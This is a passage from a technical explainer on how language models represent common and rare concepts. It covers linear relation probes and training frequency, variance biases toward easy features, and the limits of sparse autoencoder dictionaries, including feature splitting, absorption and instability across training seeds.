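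The theorem treats interference as pure noise, which is too pessimistic for real text because features there occur together in regular patterns. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress lists of which words appear in passages of internet text. The networks placed words that tend to occur together in similar directions. If "goal" and "referee" often appear in the same passage, for example, each can raise the reading for the other, which usually makes the reading more accurate. The same arrangement produced clusters of related words and circular patterns like those found in real language models. This arrangement was more common in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

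*Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes a similar distinction between incidental interference, where features overlap only because the model has too few dimensions to keep them separate, and structural interference, where the overlap reflects a real relation in the data. In its example, a model stores "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails" in three dimensions. A method that lists five separate directions would not show that the first three belong to one game and the last two to another.

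### How often a concept appears

The most direct evidence on frequency in language models comes from facts. In work published in 2025, researchers took 25 factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays or which currency a country uses, and tested how well a simple linear formula could stand in for the model's own computation. For each relation, the formula is

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

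Here $s$ is the model's vector for the subject, such as Miles Davis, and $o$ is its vector for the answer, such as "trumpet". The matrix $W$ and the offset $b$ are the same for every musician. The researchers estimated $W$ from eight examples, by measuring how small changes to $s$ change $o$, and tuned the scaling factor $\beta$ for each relation.

The researchers judged each formula mainly by its causality score. They worked backwards through the formula to find the change to Miles Davis's vector that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", then made that change in the model and checked whether it now predicted that he plays the guitar. Causality is the proportion of such edits that succeed. A second score, faithfulness, measures how often the formula's prediction matches the model's. They relied on it less because a model that gives the same answer to everything, as models often do early in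 training, is easy to match.

They measured frequency by counting how often a subject and its answer appeared in the same training sequence. Two of the models were open models from the OLMo family, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose developers had released the training data and intermediate versions. This let the researchers reconstruct the training batches in order and count co-occurrences up to any point in training, across about 2 trillion tokens. The third model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, for which they could count only over the whole training set.

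Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and answer occurred together. The correlation was weaker with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Average causality rose above 0.9 once a relation's average co-occurrence count passed a threshold, which differed between the models:

| Model | Parameters | Co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1,097 |
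| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,447 |

Relations above the threshold had high scores even in versions of OLMo that had seen only 41 billion tokens, about 2 percent of the total. So a model can learn to represent a relation linearly without a long training run if it sees examples of that relation frequently early in training.

A model can also know facts that it doesn't represent in this simple form. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, and causality for that relation was only 44 percent. Yet OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 percent of the time when given five examples in the prompt. The model must have gotten its answers some other way, perhaps by storing many of the facts separately.

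The link is strong enough that the researchers could use the quality of the linear formulas to predict how often an answer appeared in the training data. For relations they had held out, the predictions were within a factor of ten about 70 percent of the time. A predictor fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J was that accurate 65 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for one that used only GPT-J's accuracy and confidence and 31 percent for guessing the average. Predictions of how often a subject and answer occurred together were much worse, hardly better than guessing the average.

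These results don't prove that frequency causes linear representation, because the researchers didn't change how often a fact appeared and retrain the model. Relations that people write about often may also be easier in other ways. For instance, there are only about 200 countries, and many texts state their capitals and currencies in similar words. Results from 25 relations can't rule this out. The early versions of OLMo are evidence against another explanation, that linear structure comes with more training.

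The thresholds are even less certain. The larger OLMo model needed fewer than half as many co-occurrences as the smaller one, which may mean that larger models need less exposure, but the researchers say three models are too few to draw conclusions. GPT-J also had different training data, and the researchers counted its co-occurrences differently. All three models are small and old by current standards, so the range of one to four thousand is a poor guide to how many examples a current model needs. The range also applies to linear maps between pairs of things, and a single concept with its own direction might need more or fewer examples.

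### Easy features and early features

Controlled experiments can separate frequency from difficulty, though only in much smaller networks. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network to output two unrelated features of a list of 32 yes-or-no inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard one was the parity of four other inputs (whether the number of yeses was odd or even). The remaining 27 inputs were noise.

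The network learned both features perfectly, as measured on lists it had not seen. The researchers then looked at the layer just before the output and asked how much of the variation in its vectors each feature accounted for. Let $f(x)$ be the vector for input $x$ and $z(x)$ the value of the feature, both with their averages subtracted. Linear regression finds the single direction $w$ that best predicts the vector from the feature. The variance explained is

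$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|f(x) - z(x)w\|^2}{\text{average of } \|f(x)\|^2}$$

$R^2$ would be 1 if the feature's value determined the whole vector, and 0 if it gave no information about the vector. A later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports an $R^2$ of over 50 percent for the easy feature and around 5 percent for the hard one.

A network can be equally accurate on two features even when one explains ten times as much variance as the other. For two features that each split the data evenly, variance explained is proportional to the square of the length of $w$, so the easy feature's direction is about three times as long as the hard one's. The output layer can make up for this by giving the hard feature a larger weight. Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the network used both directions. Pushing the vectors along the easy direction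 flipped the network's answers about the easy feature but not about the hard one, and the reverse also held. Flipping the hard feature's answers took a much smaller push, as expected from its shorter direction.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The easy feature has a head start, since a linear readout could recover it with at least 98 percent accuracy from an untrained network with random weights. Its share of the variance also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. When the researchers trained the network to master the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more variance.

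The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. It can build "x exclusive-or y" from "x or y" and "x and y", or from "x and not y" and "y and not x". Each method leaves different intermediate results in the vector, which account for variance that the regression on the final answer doesn't count. To include them, the researchers measured how much variance the full pattern of the four relevant inputs explained. With the usual training, this measure was still much higher for the easy feature. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the measure was slightly higher for the hard feature.

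To test the effect of frequency directly, the researchers trained the same kind of network on two easy and two hard features, with one of each pair present in 50 percent of the examples and the other in 10 percent. Accuracy was perfect on all four, but the rare features explained less variance than the common ones of equal difficulty. The researchers attribute this to common features having more influence on the updates during training, so that the network learns them earlier. But some of the difference comes from the frequencies themselves. A yes-or-no feature with frequency $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50 percent and 0.09 at 10 percent, so the common feature would explain almost three times as much variance even if their directions were equally long.

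Transformers, the type of network behind language models, showed similar biases on small artificial tasks. Just before the output, simpler features accounted for more of the variance in the network's representations, as did features that the network had to report earlier in its answer. In sentences from an artificial grammar of English, a feature with many possible values, such as which noun is the subject, accounted for more variance than one with only two, such as whether that noun is singular or plural. The pattern could differ earlier in the network. For strings of nested brackets, nesting depth dominated in the part that reads the input, while the type of the first bracket dominated just before the output.

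The preference for easy features has exceptions. Networks that classified the colour, texture and shape of objects in images learned colour first. Colour also took up the most variance in plain convolutional networks, but shape did in residual networks, which add each block's input to its output. When trained with the common Adam algorithm and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the small networks slightly favoured the hard feature. Networks therefore typically favour features that are simpler, learned earlier or more frequent, but details of the architecture and training can reverse this.

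This experiment is hard to repeat in a large language model because nobody has a full list of the features the model computes. Lampinen and colleagues point to similar biases in larger networks trained on more natural data, but their example is an image classifier. For language, *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) builds on their findings to explain why a model that has learned a fact in one language may fail to recall it in another. Recall fails when the model's vectors strongly separate the two languages. The paper's hypothesis is that this separation develops when the language of a text is useful for prediction and easy to recognise, so that the model learns the distinction early and the distinction dominates its vectors. If so, an easily learned feature can make it harder for the model to form a concept that covers the same fact in every language.

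### When weak features matter

A direction's variance can also be a poor guide to how much a language model's predictions depend on it. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) tested six models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters by compressing a layer's vectors to fewer dimensions, expanding them again and measuring how much the predictions suffered. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, two directions in the final layer carried 90 percent of the variance, but removing the variation along both did no damage. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 29 to 269. The six models needed 70 to 90 percent of their dimensions to stay within 5 percent of their original perplexity.

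Quemy found the same mismatch by moving GPT-2 small's vectors a fixed distance in different directions. Moving them along the eight directions with the most variance changed the predictions about a fifth as much as moving them along random directions. Directions chosen for their effect on the output changed the predictions about ten times as much as random ones. The mismatch was largely absent from the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models, where variance was spread over many directions and the directions with the most variance were roughly the ones that mattered most for the predictions. In a middle layer, though, the two smaller Qwen models and the largest one concentrated their variance in a single direction.

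Quemy also found a large difference between common and rare tokens in GPT-2 small. The typical prediction was preserved with only 8 dimensions for the most frequent quarter of tokens, but needed more than 128 for the rarest quarter. The difference remained when he adjusted the compression to give rare tokens more weight. This fits the idea that training represents common things compactly and rare ones through many weak directions. However, the result is about tokens, and a concept can be rare even if every token in its name is common. The dimension counts are also upper limits, because a better compression method might need fewer.

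These findings matter for the tools researchers use to look for concepts. Principal component analysis, a standard method for simplifying data, keeps the directions with the most variance. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions in their network, its accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature was no better than chance until they kept at least four. They expect a similar bias in sparse autoencoders, which also learn by reducing squared error. In the simplest case, where feature directions are perpendicular and of length one, the training objective from the first section is lowest when each activation $z$ shrinks to $z - \lambda/2$, or to zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 2.5$, an activation of 3 would shrink to 1.75, and an activation of 1 would shrink to zero, even if the model relied heavily on that feature.

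Comparisons between models have the same weakness. A network that computes both an easy and a hard feature looks very similar to one that computes only the easy feature, and quite different from one that computes only the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues offer homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer do useful calculations on data that stays encrypted, so the computer's internal states look like noise to anyone without the key.

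A model may not use everything a researcher can find in its vectors. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites evidence that language models encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require, and that a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably track how much a property matters to the model's behaviour.

The strength of a feature affects later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of a finished network, with labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one, even though the network had already computed both perfectly. Later learning can therefore rely less on a weakly represented concept, even when it is just as predictive as a strongly represented one.

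## What sparse features show about common and rare concepts

In the small networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained, rare features accounted for less of the variance than common ones. Looking for a similar pattern in a large language model requires a list of its features, and a sparse autoencoder provides a partial one, called a dictionary. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published a study that used three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet to find out which concepts had their own feature. If a concept has no feature, it may be missing from the model or only from the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet is now old, but researchers who study newer models this way face the same difficulty.

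### How to tell whether a concept has a feature

The researchers gave the model a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features were active on the last token. They had Claude 3 Sonnet explain what each of the five most active features responds to. A person then judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the feature. An explanation that mentioned mid-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, would barely count, while one that said "such as" Feynman would not.

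Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the largest, with 34 million features, had gaps. Claude could list all 32 London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them, yet the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs in that dictionary. They concluded that the model probably has many more features than they had found.

That seems likely, but listing the boroughs doesn't prove that each one has its own direction. OLMo-7B could usually name a star's constellation even though a linear formula for that relation mostly failed. A model might also have learned the list as a sequence of names, since many texts contain it.

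The test can also miss features that exist. A borough's feature might be the sixth most active, or its explanation might be too vague to count. The researchers also looked only at the model's middle layer. But the test may be too lenient in some cases, because it counts a feature for part of a concept as a success.

### The threshold

To see what determines whether a concept has a feature, Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose some common and some rare concepts, all with one-word names that have few other meanings. They estimated each concept's frequency by counting how often its name appeared, with a space on either side, in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. This overcounts a few concepts, such as the element lead.

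Elements that came up often almost always had a feature, and rare or absent elements did not. The other categories followed the same pattern, with a similar threshold. The change was gradual, so the researchers looked for the frequency at which a concept becomes more likely than not to have a feature. For each dictionary, this frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A feature is live if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens, and dead otherwise.

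| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features | One over the number of live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 970 per billion tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 370 per billion tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 83 per billion tokens |

A concept that appears 200 times in a billion tokens would probably have a feature in the largest of the three dictionaries but not in the other two. The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but so many of its features are dead that the frequency at which a concept is likely to have a feature is only about 12 times lower.

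By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. If 65 percent of the features were still dead, the dictionary would need almost 3 billion in total. It would also need more training text. If an autoencoder needs 1,000 examples of a concept to learn a feature for it, it would need 12 billion tokens for a concept that appears once in 12 million, and a trillion for one that appears once in a billion. These figures are rough at best, because they extend a rule based on three dictionaries to one with about 80 times as many live features.

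The autoencoder's training objective helps explain why frequency matters. In the simple case where feature directions are perpendicular and of length one, adding a feature for a concept with frequency $p$ and activation $z$ lowers the objective by

$$p\left(z - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

as long as $z$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. Templeton and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5. If a concept has an activation of 10, a concept that is a thousand times rarer would need an activation of about 240 to lower the objective by as much. When the number of features is limited, most of them will therefore go to common concepts.

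This doesn't explain why the threshold is so close to one over the number of live features. Templeton and colleagues speculate that Zipf's law may be involved. Under this law, the $n$th most common item has a frequency of about $c/n$, for some constant $c$. If a dictionary's $N$ live features covered the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency of about $c/N$. That matches the measurements if $c$ is slightly below one, but Zipf's law doesn't require that. Many features also respond to things other than named concepts, such as a position in a list or a piece of code syntax, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

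### Whether the gap is in the model or the autoencoder

Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoders on a mixture of text very similar to the one Claude 3 Sonnet had learned from. A concept that was rare in the autoencoders' training data was therefore also rare in the model's, and the researchers could not tell which rarity mattered. Either could matter, because training favours common concepts in both the autoencoders and the model.

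Some of the gaps come from the size of the dictionary. Near the features for San Francisco, the two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features that the smallest one lacked. All three dictionaries describe the same model, so the smallest was missing something the model represents.

The autoencoder's training data can also leave gaps. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) showed this in *Decoding Dark Matter* by changing the data while keeping the model the same. They started with a public autoencoder for the open model Gemma 2B. The autoencoder had 16,384 features and had learned from a large collection of web pages. They picked 13.9 million tokens from this collection that resembled a small sample of physics papers, and trained the autoencoder further on them. For comparison, they trained another copy further on the whole collection.

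They then listed the ten tokens that each feature most strongly promotes as the model's next word, and checked which tokens from physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised autoencoder covered a much larger share of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms. Both autoencoders had the same number of features and used the same language model, so the difference came from the choice of text. An experiment with toxic text gave similar results.

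This measure is about tokens, and a token can appear on a feature's list even if the feature doesn't stand for a concept. With ten tokens per feature, a dictionary of 16,384 features can list at most 163,840 different tokens, fewer than the roughly 256,000 in Gemma's vocabulary. The text used to train the dictionary therefore partly determines which tokens it covers.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether the features of specialised autoencoders affected a model's output. They used a classifier that had learned to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. Removing features that carried information about gender raised accuracy on the worst-classified group by 12.5 percent, so the specialised features seem to capture something the classifier used.

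The training objective matters too. An autoencoder normally minimises its average loss, and a rare concept hardly affects an average. Muhamed and colleagues also tried a "tilted" loss, which gives more weight to examples that the autoencoder handles badly:

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $N$ is the number of examples and $t$ controls the tilt. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one example containing a rare concept has a loss of 5. In an ordinary average, the rare example has 1 percent of the weight. With $t = 1$ it has about 36 percent, and with $t = 5$ it has nearly all of it. Muhamed and colleagues report that autoencoders trained this way detect rare concepts better but give less precise control over individual concepts. Two researchers could therefore study the same model with dictionaries of the same size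 and disagree about which concepts the model has features for.

A concept without its own feature may also be represented by a combination of features, like New York City in the earlier example. For these reasons, the threshold rule is better evidence about sparse autoencoders than about Claude. It is consistent with rare concepts being harder for the model to express, but the rule would probably be much the same if the model represented rare and common concepts equally well.

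### Comparing features with human labels

The results of judging features by written explanations depend heavily on the judge. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features with labels that people had already given to images. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on the vectors of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. The images were bird photographs labeled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape, and everyday scenes labeled for 80 kinds of object.

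To measure how well a feature matches a label, they used the $F_1$ score, which combines two proportions. Suppose 80 images show a striped breast, and a feature is active on 50 images, 40 of which show one. The feature is right on 80 percent of the images where it is active, and it finds 50 percent of the striped breasts. Its $F_1$ score is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.62$$

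Purple underparts were one of the failures. None of the four images that most strongly activated the features matched to this label showed a bird with purple underparts. Klotz and colleagues think the autoencoder had too few examples to learn a dedicated feature, because very few birds in the collection have purple underparts. The autoencoder had learned only from this collection, while CLIP had learned from a far larger set of images, so the failure was probably due to rarity in the autoencoder's data.

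This is only one example, and not every failure involved such a rare attribute. Three of the four images for orange upperparts showed birds that were orange underneath, so the features seemed to capture the colour but not its location. A feature matched to sports balls responded to tennis scenes in general, including one with no visible ball.

The labels also give some evidence that a concept can be spread over several features. Groups of up to three features matched the labels better than single features did. When the researchers allowed up to 20 features per label, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer. "Yellow head" and "yellow throat", for instance, might share a feature for yellow and differ in the others. Even with groups of features, every type of autoencoder scored well below linear probes trained on the same vectors, so the autoencoders missed some information that was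 easy to read from the vectors.

Klotz and colleagues also scored an autoencoder with random weights. Its score rose steadily as the number of features went from 128 to 4,096, because more features mean more chances for one of them to match a label by luck. If each random feature has a 0.1 percent chance of looking like a good match, the chance that at least one does is 12 percent with 128 features and 98 percent with 4,096. An autoencoder with more features can therefore appear to cover more concepts even if it has learned nothing about them, so the researchers subtracted the random score from their results.

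Chance matches are less of a concern for the study of Claude, because it considered five features per concept regardless of dictionary size, and such matches should be about as likely for rare elements as for common ones. But the problem would affect anyone who searches a whole dictionary for the feature that best fits a concept.

A feature that matches a concept well may still be responding to something that merely tends to accompany it. Klotz and colleagues checked for this by editing one thing in an image, such as making a bird's plain breast spotted or removing an umbrella from a street scene, and testing whether the matched features switched on or off as they should. For one common type of autoencoder trained on CLIP's vectors for the birds, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 features, but their features responded much less reliably to the edits. The decline was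 milder with DINOv2, and some types of autoencoder showed little or none. The researchers recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but their largest had only 4,096 features, and the best size for a large language model could be very different.

### What larger dictionaries still leave out

Templeton and colleagues think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. With current methods, finding them all in every layer would take more computing power than training the model did. If the part of the vectors that the dictionary fails to rebuild consisted entirely of rarer features, a large enough dictionary would account for it.

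Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence against this. They studied autoencoders for three open models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. For each token, they computed the error by subtracting the autoencoder's reconstruction from the model's vector. They then tried to predict the error from the model's vector with a linear formula. They fitted the formulas on 150,000 tokens and tested them on another 97,000.

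A linear formula should work if the error consists of missing features. Suppose the feature directions are perpendicular and of length one, and the dictionary lacks some of them but handles the rest perfectly. The error is then

$$e(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{missing}} \left(a_i \cdot f(x)\right)a_i$$

Each term is the component of $f(x)$ along a missing direction $a_i$, so the sum is a linear function of $f(x)$. Errors that arise in other ways need not be linear in $f(x)$.

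The formulas explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the errors, depending on the autoencoder. Engels and colleagues call the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers they studied, when the dictionaries grew but the number of active features stayed the same, the linear part of the error shrank while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. The features that larger dictionaries gain therefore seem to come from the linear part. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat.

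They also trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, and the nonlinear part may contain some ordinary features. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise.

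Larger and smaller autoencoders also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. If the errors came mainly from rare concepts that larger autoencoders pick up one at a time, one might expect the error to drop sharply on some tokens and hardly change on others. A better method of choosing which features to activate also made little difference, reducing the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent and leaving the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

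It isn't clear what the nonlinear error consists of, but Engels and colleagues suggest that some of it may be nonlinear transformations of features, which a sparse autoencoder might never learn. If so, the threshold rule would not apply to everything a model represents. A concept stored this way would have no feature in a dictionary of any size, even if it were common and the model relied on it.

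### Concepts that image generators leave out

Rarity may also affect what a model produces. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared real images with the output of four image generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They took 10,000 images with captions from LAION-5B, the web collection on which the generators had been trained, and had each generator make an image from each caption. They then ran the real and generated images through DINOv2 and a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features. For each feature $k$ they computed

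$$\delta_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(g_k - r_k)}}$$

where $g_k$ is the feature's average activation on the generated images and $r_k$ is its average on the real ones. A score of 0.5 means that the averages are equal. The researchers called a concept suppressed if its score was below 0.1 and exaggerated if it was above 0.9, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.2 in average activation.

Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, while exaggerated ones included palm trees, wood textures and the shadows under animals. Some gaps appeared in only one generator, such as a pan that Kandinsky left out but the other three drew. The scores of the two versions of Stable Diffusion had a correlation of 0.82, but version 1.5's scores had correlations of only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. The generators had all learned from the same collection, so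 the differences between them must partly come from their design or training. Further training on human preferences also brought Stable Diffusion 1.5 closer to the real images.

Bohacek and colleagues found that concepts rare in the real images tended to have larger discrepancies, especially suppressed concepts. However, this result depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose a concept appears in 10 of the 10,000 real images, with an activation of 5 each time. Its average activation over all the images is 0.005, so a generator that never produced it would still score 0.499. To count as suppressed, the concept would need an activation of about 2,200 in each of those ten images.

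The comparison covers only finished images, so it doesn't show whether a generator lacks a concept or represents it but fails to draw it. It also detects only concepts that DINOv2 and the autoencoder capture. If a concept is too rare to have a feature in the autoencoder's dictionary, a generator could always omit it without affecting any of the scores.

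## Whether there is one natural set of basic features

A concept's description length depends on the dictionary, and researchers get different dictionaries for the same model when they change the autoencoder's size, training text or objective. These differences would matter little if each dictionary captured part of one underlying set of features. If there is no such set, a concept's description length is a property of the autoencoder rather than of the model.

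*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of features canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its features breaks down into smaller ones). There is evidence that the dictionaries researchers get in practice meet none of these conditions.

### Different runs, different features

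An autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed, using the same model and the same text in the same order. Each feature has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. For each kind of direction, they found the best one-to-one pairing between the features of two runs, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

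Only 30 percent of features were shared between runs for dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 percent for dictionaries of about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Paulo and Belrose also compared nine runs on Pythia and found that about 35 percent of a run's features had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

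The unmatched features were often meaningful. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation of it predicted well where it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of letters inside longer words. So for the same model, this concept has a description length of one with one seed and presumably more than one with another.

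Overlap was higher with longer training and lower with larger dictionaries. Autoencoders trained with the penalty on total activation described in the first section were more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller dictionaries of the older type and found that more than 90 percent of features were shared.

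Autoencoders also agree on more features when they are trained on more text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did after 50 million. Yet the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt the model's vectors almost as well as the reference did. Two autoencoders can therefore both do well at rebuilding vectors, the usual test of quality, while sharing hardly any features.

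Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that don't recur. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on a middle layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar direction. The average was about 75 percent, but few features were near it. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The average is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because the model and autoencoders were small and because only the decoder directions had to match.

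The unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones, and they tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their explanations, compared with 11 percent of those for stable features. Switching off unstable features also had much less effect on the model's predictions, even though Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four of them for every stable one to make up for the difference in frequency.

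Although the unstable directions differed from run to run, together they covered much the same part of the space each time. An autoencoder may therefore find the right region of the space but divide it up arbitrarily, in one of several valid ways.

This narrows the objection, since common features are mostly stable. But concepts that seem hard for a model to express are often rare, and whether a rare concept has its own feature may depend on the choice of seed.

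### Splitting and absorption

Dictionary size affects common concepts as well. In an early example of feature splitting, a feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. The San Francisco feature in Claude 3 Sonnet split similarly.

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only divide up what smaller ones already contain. They added features from a larger dictionary for GPT-2 to a smaller one, one at a time. Some features made the rebuilt vectors more accurate, so they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made the vectors less accurate, because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information, which was then counted twice. Some of these resembled several features in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that the larger dictionary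 had combined them.

An example with coloured shapes shows why an autoencoder might learn features for combinations of concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe any coloured shape with two active features, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine features can have one for each combination, so that only one feature is active at a time. Training rewards having few active features, so an autoencoder with room for nine will learn the combinations. Expressing "blue square" then takes one feature instead of two, but expressing "blue" takes three instead of one, because it is now "blue square or blue circle or blue triangle".

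Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that using larger dictionaries is unlikely to produce a canonical set of features, and recommended choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

Absorption is a related problem that is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a public autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short". The dictionary had a separate feature for "short", whose direction contained a small "starts with S" component. That component was about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature was about five times as active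 on that word, so it supplied roughly the same amount of first-letter information. When the researchers removed this component, the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

The training objective encourages absorption whenever one feature implies another. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular unit vectors, and the word "short" activates both at strength 1. Two separate features have a total activation of 2, but a single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Using the single feature therefore lowers the autoencoder's penalty by $0.59\lambda$ each time the word appears, with no loss of accuracy.

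Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder's feature for the more general one stopped responding whenever the specific one was present. Absorption also appeared in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. A general concept can then only be stated with a list of exceptions. For example, "starts with S" becomes "the S feature, or the 'short' feature, and so on for every absorbed word". A linear probe on the same vectors still identifies first letters better than any of the autoencoders' features.

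### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that all of this is compatible with a single underlying set of features. They start from an exact form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some dictionary of $M$ features reproduces the model's vector for every possible text without error, with at most $K$ features active at once. They prove that, under certain conditions, this dictionary is unique among efficient ones, and they call its features atomic.

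Suppose a rival dictionary with $m$ features, at most $k$ of them active at once, also reproduces every vector exactly. According to the theorem:

- $k$ cannot be less than $K$.
- If $m$ is less than $M$, then $k$ is at least $2K$.
- If $m = M$ and $k = K$, the rival is the same dictionary with its features in a different order.

For example, if the atomic dictionary has 100,000 features and needs at most 32 of them for any text, any smaller exact dictionary needs at least 64 for some text. Larger dictionaries that need at least as many active features as the atomic one are still possible, but they have no advantage in length.

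As in compressed sensing, the theorem requires the directions in both dictionaries to be well spread. This means that any combination of up to twice the permitted number of directions must produce a vector whose length is at least a fixed fraction of the length of the list of activations.

It also requires the features to be "rich". For every set of $K$ features, there must be texts that activate only features in that set, with strengths too varied to fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional spaces. The coloured shapes fail this condition because no plain shape is both red and blue. The nine-feature dictionary also works only if "blue" and "square" always occur in the same proportion. A vector with 0.3 of "blue" and 0.9 of "square" is not a multiple of one with equal amounts of each, so no single "blue square" direction can reproduce both. If the proportions vary freely, the nine-feature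 dictionary is no longer exact, and the six original features are better.

No finite collection of texts is rich if $K$ is two or more, because a finite number of points fits on a finite number of lines. The richness condition is therefore an idealisation, as is the assumption of no error. The theorem shows what follows if an exact sparse dictionary exists. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one could treat such a strong conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis.

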